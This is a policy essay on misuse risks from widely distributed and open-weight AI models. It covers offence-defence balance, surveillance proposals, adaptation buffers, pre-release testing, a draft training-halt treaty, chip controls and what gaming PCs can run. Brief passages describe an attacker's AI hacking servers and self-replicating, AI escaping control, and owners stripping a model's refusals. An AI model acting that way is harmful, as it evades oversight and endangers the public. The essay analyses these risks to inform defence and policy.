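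Another reader pointed out that if the first attack wins, the first group to have AGI could use the same power to stop anyone else from getting it. The reply was that a responsible group might be able to do this but hesitate because the operation could be bloody, and a worse group might then act instead. Herd later added that the first groups would probably try to stop the spread, even at some risk. He also thinks the world could survive for a time if a few governments each controlled an AGI, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. A reader of *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* suggested a larger number, about a hundred, with ordinary people renting AGI under limits on the values they could give it.

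Herd's scenario requires much more than a gaming PC. His attacker's AI builds hidden, self-replicating factories and uses them to make itself more intelligent. Someone could reasonably find this far-fetched and still worry that an obedient home system could help its owner make a pathogen, because that would not require the system to improve itself or defeat an army.

### Rules that bind only one side

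Herd mentions that Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reached similar conclusions in a 2022 essay, "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?". Byrnes was concerned with AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including by provoking nuclear war. But a human attacker, like such an AI, can ignore the law, social norms and caution that restrain defenders.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) argues that the law restricts defenders more than attackers. People and companies who use AI for defence are liable for what it does, so their systems have to stay within the law. A private security firm can protect its clients' computers but has limited rights on anyone else's. Police have wider powers, but only within their own territory and after somebody has broken the law. An attacker's AI can ignore these limits, spreading to any server it can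 hack and paying people with stolen money.

Good intentions and an equally capable system may do little to help a home user stop someone else's misuse. Suppose she suspects that a man in another city is designing a pathogen with the same model she has. She cannot lawfully break into his PC to find out, and if it is offline, her AI cannot reach it. The most she can do is report him. The police then need enough evidence to act, and a private conversation with an offline model does not provide it.

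Caution slows defenders even when the law is on their side. A hospital has to test a software update before installing it, because a crash could harm patients. An attacker doesn't have to worry about crashing the hospital's computers.

The same 2025 essay also lists defenders' advantages: money, staff, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities, all of which are harder for a criminal to get. Defenders can also build several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. That may be enough against most attacks. But the essay warns that layers in one field do not make up for defeat in another if the attacker needs to win only there; excellent computer security, for example, would not stop an epidemic.

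Governments could give defenders more freedom to search and intervene, but the essay notes that this might itself threaten people or make their lives worse.

### The danger of watching everyone

If a Type-1 vulnerability appeared and the materials were widely available, Bostrom thinks states would have to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates what this might involve with the system of compulsory neck-worn cameras that Drago and Laine cite. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world economic output. It would also cover offline PCs, without the authorities having to break any encryption, because the cameras would show them what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

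Bostrom himself raises some objections to such surveillance. It could protect dictators from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. People who believed everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. Some countries would refuse to take part, so the scheme might need a world authority strong enough to compel them. If followers of a bad ideology took control of that authority, the result might be irreversible. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

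Waiting until the threat is obvious may leave too little time to build a surveillance system of this kind. Bostrom thinks building one would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this too could make oppression more likely. Herd mentions a less intrusive idea from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which is to use encryption to let AI systems monitor for danger without a general loss of privacy. Herd doesn't know whether this is possible.

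Supporters of wide distribution can fairly say that a remedy like Bostrom's might be as harmful as the misuse it is meant to prevent. Their opponents can reply that this is a reason to be careful about which models developers publish. A developer can withhold a dangerous model without monitoring anyone's home, but once millions of people have copies, finding the few who misuse it could mean monitoring all of them.

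## The case for preparing before capabilities spread

A developer who withholds a dangerous model cannot stop other people from making a similar one, and the cost of doing so falls every year. Some researchers therefore think governments should expect dangerous capabilities to reach private computers and use the time before then to build defences.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of the argument that wide distribution spreads misuse, but she rejects nonproliferation, her term for keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She thinks it would fail and damage people's freedom.

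### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner's reason is that a policy can target either the frontier of AI or a fixed level of capability. A government can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the frontier, where developers need enormous data centres. But to stop a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage, it has to control a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach.

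She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking in the same way. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, bombs still need a lot of enriched uranium. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that controlling them has taken a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

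Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model:

1. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power. The hardware available at the time turns this into a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*).
2. The training algorithm turns those operations into a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*).
3. Performance therefore depends on spending: *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).
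4. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same spending buys better performance each year.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed to recognise images at a set accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years. Pilz and colleagues cite a case with a similar drop, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

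Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more and more people can afford to train a model with a given performance. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Suppose that a model with some dangerous "Capability X" costs $200 million to train today, and that the cost halves every six and a half months. A leading AI company can spend $100 million on training, a smaller company $1 million and an individual $1,000.

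| Time from now | Cost of training a model with X | Who can newly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | Nobody |
| About half a year | $100 million | The leading company |
| About 4 years | $1 million | The smaller company |
| About 9½ years | $1,000 | The individual |

The leading company discovers the danger first, about nine years before the individual can reproduce it. By then the company has much better models, because its budget still buys 100,000 times as much computing power as hers. In reality leading companies also raise their budgets, which extends their lead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The lead matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains a company almost nothing,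 and everyone else catches up.

The nine-year estimate holds only if people have to train the models they use. But someone with a gaming PC only has to wait until a developer publishes a model that has Capability X and is small enough to run on her PC. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

Estimates of how long it takes before a capable model can run at home range from months to years. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Vitalik Buterin puts the gap between supercomputer and laptop at about five years. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for gaming cards is 6 to 12 months.

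### Using the delay

Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She says she isn't an expert in computer security or biology, but suggests some preparations for each. For computer security, governments could help power and water operators rework their defences, encourage companies to build new security tools with the best AI available, and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund drugs that work against many viruses.

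As with Drago and Laine's proposals, few of these measures require ordinary owners to do anything with their AI systems. Several would also help in a natural epidemic. But someone has to pay for these defences even though the attacks may never come.

She suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay publishing open-weight versions of new capabilities, and she supports such limited delays. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. By 2026 this view had become fairly mainstream. That year's *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, gave society's resilience its own main heading because growing misuse had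 shown that prevention was not enough.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to shift the offence-defence balance towards defence. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to the growing movement for faster technological progress. Buterin's alternative, "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as these don't hand more power to a central authority.

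In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that decentralisation depends on defence. Free societies do well when people can easily protect themselves. When attacking is easier, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He therefore thinks many enthusiasts for decentralised AI give too little attention to defence. If everyone had powerful AI and attackers had the advantage, someone might cause a catastrophe, or become everyone's protector and stay in power permanently. Buterin takes this danger about as seriously as Bostrom does, but cites Bostrom's compulsory neck-worn cameras as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid.

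He illustrates his programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories identify the virus, and a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it within a day. Medical facilities everywhere can expect open-source instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. A man with an immune condition runs an AI assistant locally that uses air-quality data to recommend the safest restaurants. Most people rely on air filters, and about 60% of them wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The disease is gone two months later.

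The man's AI is useful to him, but it does little to stop the epidemic. The filters, sensors and masks contribute most, and they would work equally well if the AI ran in a data centre. Buterin wants AI on consumer hardware mainly for privacy and control. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he says he is "deeply scared" that people will get used to feeding their entire lives to cloud-based AI. He runs an open-weight model on a laptop with a gaming graphics chip, keeps it in a restricted part of the system, and requires his approval before it messages anyone else. He thinks software that serves its user could also help people recognise scams.

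Buterin says local AI is still far too weak for many of the tasks that matter most to him. The model on his laptop wrote a game of Snake at the first attempt but failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code, so he sent the problem to Claude, which solved it. For now, the local model's weakness also limits what an attacker can do with the same laptop.

#### Limits on the largest systems

Buterin found the most convincing criticism of his 2023 essay to be that the world might not have time. If superintelligence could arrive within about six years, people would need to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up defence. He responded with two proposals.

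The first is legal liability. Buterin would like users to be liable for harm they cause with AI, since they decide what to do with it. He admits that a user may be anonymous or unable to pay for a catastrophe. A lawsuit is also unlikely to deter someone who is willing to die. But Buterin would also extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during an attack. A company that might have to pay for damage done through its hacked computers would have a strong reason to secure them before any attack, though this rule would also punish some victims of hacking.

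If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to all such chips at once, so that no government could quietly spare its own army. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware because he wants to avoid putting "spy chips or kill switches" in people's laptops. He thinks that having to go online every week would annoy people enough to stop governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

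These positions are consistent if the most dangerous AI needs a very large number of chips at first. The pause would slow the training of new models but do nothing about capabilities that people already had on their PCs. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps to gain time for building defences.

### Project Glasswing as a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately tried to create a buffer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. They could use the model to scan their own networks and repair weaknesses before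 anyone else learned of them.

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to the leading American models in Z.ai's own hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's head start over open-weight models therefore lasted roughly five months.

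For some tasks the head start was shorter, so defenders can't estimate how long a buffer will last without knowing which capability it covers. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in tests by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well as Mythos at finding one common kind of flaw, which lets a website's user see other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. For that task, the head start was only two or three months.

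Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the web browser Firefox alone, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues found that new AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But these figures measure only discoveries. Judging whether Glasswing worked requires knowing how many of the flaws the maintainers had repaired by the end of August, and how many users had installed the repairs. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed.

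Glasswing also left out most defenders. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that defenders could not use the most advanced model while attackers were getting open-weight models nearly as good. Being left out did less harm where Glasswing members maintained widely used software, since a repaired browser protects anyone who updates it. But a hospital's own old booking system was no safer unless somebody examined it.

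Such capabilities have probably not reached home PCs yet. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a gaming PC. But defenders would be unwise to count on this delay. Saxe expects criminals to run large open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. An attacker could then use such a model from an ordinary laptop, without the provider's monitoring, long before the laptop could run the model itself.

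### When the buffer is too short

A buffer is useful only if somebody notices that it has begun. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combined roughly fifteen tests of hacking ability, so anyone who had planned by extending that trend would have expected such a model too late. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may overlook a dangerous capability until after they have released the model. Dangerous capabilities also will not always appear first at the largest companies. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar specialised tools could help people develop bioweapons.

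They propose more testing, with rules requiring leading developers to report the results to governments. Toner points to trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Such trials can provide a warning before the capability fully arrives. In 2025 she thought this warning had already come for novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of giving such novices meaningful help.

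Her example leaves open whether anyone can build defences fast enough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that lag applies here, the largest open-weight models would have reached the same point by some time in 2026, but a new vaccine can take years. The best answer is to start with defences that don't depend on knowing the details of the threat. A government can buy masks and improve ventilation without knowing which virus is coming or waiting for an AI company's test results.

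The lag could also shrink. Z.ai said that all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the training that follows a model's first and largest stage. People with enough skill and computing power could try to improve their copies of GLM-5.2 in the same way. Toner had raised a similar worry, that new techniques might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

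Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying publication, but only if every developer with a comparable model does so. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not bind Z.ai, which delayed publication by two weeks. The case for preparing is weakest here, because the capable developer least willing to wait determines how long the buffer lasts.

Toner doesn't claim her approach will always work. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and AI that escapes control, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks using the available time is better than trying to restrict access for ever. Pilz and colleagues expect some capabilities, perhaps in biotechnology, to favour attackers so heavily that even a better model could not defend against them. They want governments to be ready to limit the development and spread of such models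 before these capabilities become widely available.

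## The case for testing or stopping dangerous models before release

Some dangers may emerge faster than anyone can build defences against them, as Pilz and colleagues expect in parts of biotechnology. The best remaining chance to prevent harm in these cases is to act before a developer publishes the model's weights, while only one company has them and a government knows whom to inspect or order to stop.

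People who take this view disagree about how strict the rules should be. The mildest proposal would require developers to test capable models before release. A stricter one would make them delay or withhold the weights of any model above some level of capability. The strictest is an international halt on training such models.

Even Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, accepts that publishing weights calls for extra caution. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the safety organisation Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), concludes that an open-weight model should trigger a response at a lower level of tested capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it after release.

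They also note that running and altering the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which mostly limits misuse to well-resourced people. Models that run on home PCs lack that barrier. If a small model had the same dangerous capability as a large one, the case for withholding the small model would be stronger.

### Testing, and acting on the results

Dario Amodei fears that biological attackers will outpace defenders. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would use the results to judge whether open-weight models are more dangerous, rather than deciding in advance. He doesn't say what result should stop a release, or who would have the power to stop it.

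An open-weight model needs a harsher test than a closed one, because whoever downloads it can retrain it. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 and trained them to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to see how dangerous a misused copy could be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on questions about practical biology. Rival open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what people could already get, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

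OpenAI was judging marginal risk, a standard that gives the least careful developer a lot of influence. Once one company has published a model with a dangerous skill, the next can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk.

Tests also have a limit that more money may not remove. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

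As a partial remedy, Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker in advance, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model might be useless to a beginner with a month to spend but very useful to a funded team that includes a biologist. For home systems, the obvious case to test is one person with little money and plenty of time.

If tests cannot establish that a model is safe, there has to be a rule for whether to release it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a rule that favors protecting the public. Developers would release a model openly only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be managed, and could give more limited access in the meantime. Many AI companies have made a weaker promise in their safety policies, which commit them to specific precautions if a model passes a set level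 of capability. These precautions can include not releasing the model.

These policies are mostly voluntary, and each company sets its own levels. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for turning a worrying test result into a decision not to release them.

### An international halt

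The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to step in before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Their main fear is an AI far cleverer than people that nobody can control, but they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

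| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban |
| More than 10²³, to retrain a model older than the treaty | Ban |

Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses, and they chose cautious ones. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when they wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the upper limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other treaty proposals that would allow only a single international laboratory to train models above a threshold, which is 10²³ operations in one proposal and 10²⁴ in the other.

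MIRI's draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips to be kept in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming PCs fall far below the limit. On NVIDIA's specifications, its RTX 5090 gaming card has about 0.4 times the speed of an H100, so an owner would need nearly forty to reach it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the same efficiency, one RTX 5090 would take roughly nine months to perform 10²² operations and 75 years to perform 10²⁴.

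The exemption for home computers might not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes forty gaming cards today would take one card in a little over three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

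Inspectors who watched only data centres would therefore miss a growing amount of dangerous training. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so. They would rather ban research that reduces the computing power needed for training, and check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

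Limits on training don't stop people from running a dangerous model that somebody else has trained, unless the limits arrive before that model exists. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training. They accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already in circulation. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many were open-weight. Without a treaty, developers add more capable models to that stock every year.

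### Where each measure acts

Governments can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the home PC, and each leaves something out.

| Point of control | Possible measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | Export licences, registers of buyers | Chips already sold or made elsewhere |
| Training | Limits on computation, inspections | Finished models, and cheaper methods |
| Release | Compulsory tests, delays, refusals | Developers in other countries |
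| Hosting of downloads | Removal of files, licence terms, liability | Copies that people already have |
| Private use | Criminal law, searches of computers | Offline use that nobody suspects |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on controlling chips, either by restricting who can get them or by building in controls that let only authorised people run very large groups of them. The United States already restricts chip exports, and in October 2023 it extended its controls on sales to China to include the RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's fastest gaming card. NVIDIA responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese buyers. Such rules hinder foreign developers who want to link many cards together for training, but they don't affect an American with one gaming PC or anyone who already owns a card.

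Amodei supports tighter chip controls, mainly to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful AI. He also expects the controls to slow the training of models outside American jurisdiction. But he acknowledges that Chinese companies can partly make up for a chip shortage through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese companies may also need American chips less than they used to. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* claims that Z.ai trained GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

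The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to test before release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. A voluntary code helps companies comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to build in safeguards and warn users before publishing a model, because monitoring the model afterwards is hard.

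The EU's threshold is a poor guide to models that people run at home. gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. That is half the threshold, and most models small enough for a gaming card take fewer operations. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may also be more capable than its own training total suggests. For models run at home, the Commission's power to designate models by capability matters more than the threshold.

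In the United States, mandatory testing was still a proposal in early October 2026. President Trump signed an order in June reviving a pre-release safety review that he had abolished 17 months earlier, according to the trade site PPC Land. But in August his administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary tests, according to two sources cited in The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. That month Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a PC with one graphics card. Meta said it would give its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases. California requires leading developers to disclose how they manage risks, but not to pass a test.

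American officials have also considered regulating the companies that host models. PPC Land describes a possible White House order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation blocked it, although opinion in the administration has since shifted. Such an order might protect the hosts' customers from an insecure model. It would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse because, as Amodei says of a ban on businesses using Chinese models, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

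### Restraint by one country and by one company

In June 2026 the US government ordered limits on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new closed models from Anthropic. Within days, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Z.ai is based in Beijing, so the order did not bind it.

The order may still have kept something from attackers, because GLM-5.2 was not equal to the best American models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes later tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.2 failed all of a set of difficult hacking tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed 4% of them. One country's restraint therefore gains time, perhaps only a few months, until someone elsewhere publishes a comparable model. Defenders can lose out during that time. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when American models refused to help.

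In August, Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for weaknesses. This is evidence that Chinese developers don't always publish as fast as they can. But once the weights were out, other developers released altered versions within days.

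CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the model's release. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American models in cyber capabilities. The estimate could help defenders decide what to prepare for, but it came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

The GLM-5.3 licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This gives Z.ai some influence over large hosting companies, which it can identify and sue, but none over someone who runs a copy privately. Even clear prohibitions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

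### Objections

Rules that bind only American or European developers would miss most of the leading open-weight models. A September 2026 Mozilla survey, summarised in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), found that the strongest were overwhelmingly Chinese. Scher and colleagues agree that no country can solve the problem alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing for biological dangers, because it has as much reason as anyone to fear AI-made biological weapons. Z.ai's delay, though voluntary, makes this cooperation a little more plausible.

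A new rule also cannot retrieve copies that people already have. Supporters reply that it can still keep the next, more dangerous model out of circulation. That reply is weaker if people can greatly improve the old models, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. MIRI's proposed treaty would limit retraining to 10²³ operations, which addresses this for companies with large computers. An owner with one RTX 5090 would need more than seven years to reach that limit, so the treaty would not restrict what she did at home, including removing a model's refusals, which takes far less computation.

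Howard objected that licensing would lead to surveillance of personal computers. Testing and release rules can avoid this because they apply to developers, but a halt on training is harder to enforce without such surveillance. Under MIRI's draft treaty, forty friends who linked their gaming PCs over the internet to train a model would need monitoring just as a data centre would. The authorities might never find out unless one of the friends told them. Scher and colleagues would ban research into this kind of distributed training. They argue that having no treaty threatens freedom more than having one, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close will find this less persuasive.

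Critics also suspect that safety rules would protect the leading companies, which can most easily afford the tests. Amodei welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities, and he wants closed models to face the same tests as open-weight ones. Closed models could still gain an advantage, because if developers must withhold open-weight models at a lower level of capability than closed ones, as Tse and colleagues recommend, the most capable models on sale will always be closed.

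Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American companies the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan works only if some models are both good enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist, but concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

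## What a gaming PC can run, and how far it trails the best models

Whether a published model can run at home depends mainly on how much memory the graphics card has and how fast the card can read it.

### Fitting a model into memory

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. That is why GLM-5.2, with about 753 billion parameters, takes up 1.5 terabytes. Owners can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, which specialists call quantisation. At 4 bits a weight can have only 16 different values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The sums are then easy:

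- A model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 billion × ½ byte = 16 GB. It fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.
- GLM-5.2 needs 753 billion × ½ byte, or about 377 GB. That would fill nearly twelve RTX 5090s.

Rounding makes a model less accurate. The loss is usually small at 4 bits but grows quickly below that. Epoch AI warns that more extreme compression tends to make the answers much worse.

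The card also needs room for working memory. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The software stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This cache grows with the length of the text. In its August 2025 study of gaming cards, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. It also assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, because 4-bit files take up slightly more than half a byte for each one. On these assumptions, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion parameters. The limit for the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, is about 27 billion.

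Eight thousand tokens is roughly 6,000 English words, which is enough for a conversation but not for a long project. Many recent models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that such answers can average 20,000 tokens. At that length, the cache takes about 16 GB, half the card's memory, and the largest model that fits has only about 25 billion parameters. Some newer designs have much smaller caches, so the limit varies by model.

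### Running it at a useful speed

To produce one token, the card has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090's as 1,792 GB per second. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 16 GB, the ceiling is 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second, around twenty times as fast as most people read. A typical pair of fast modules of ordinary PC system memory delivers about 96 GB per second, which lowers the ceiling for the same model to 96 ÷ 16 = 6 tokens per second.

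The card also has to read the cache. A 7 GB cache brings the total read to 23 GB per token and lowers the maximum speed from 112 to 78 tokens per second.

Owners whose graphics cards are too small can keep part of a model in system memory, but even a small part slows the whole model down. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, with 25 GB on the card and 10 GB in system memory. For each token, the card processes its share in 14 milliseconds and the system memory portion takes another 104, which works out to about 8.5 tokens per second. A card with the same bandwidth and room for the whole model would generate about 51 tokens per second.

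A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids this problem. Much of its network consists of small parts, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The PC still has to store all the experts, but it reads far less at each step. Osman (2026) says in *The Desktop Frontier* that GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. The table compares it with a smaller mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba and with an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

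| Model, at 4 bits | Storage | Read per token | Ceiling on an RTX 5090 | Ceiling in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 16 GB | 112 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B (35 billion, 3 billion used) | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | About 1,200 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion, 40 billion used) | 377 GB | 20 GB | Does not fit | About 5 tokens/s, with enough memory |

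Real speeds are lower, because the PC has other work to do between reads.

Mixture-of-experts models are faster, but they need more memory than dense models to perform equally well. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, compares models on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Alibaba's dense Qwen3.5 27B scored 42. Its 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 37, and its 122-billion-parameter one scored 42. A dense model is therefore usually the better choice for someone whose graphics card is fast but has little memory.

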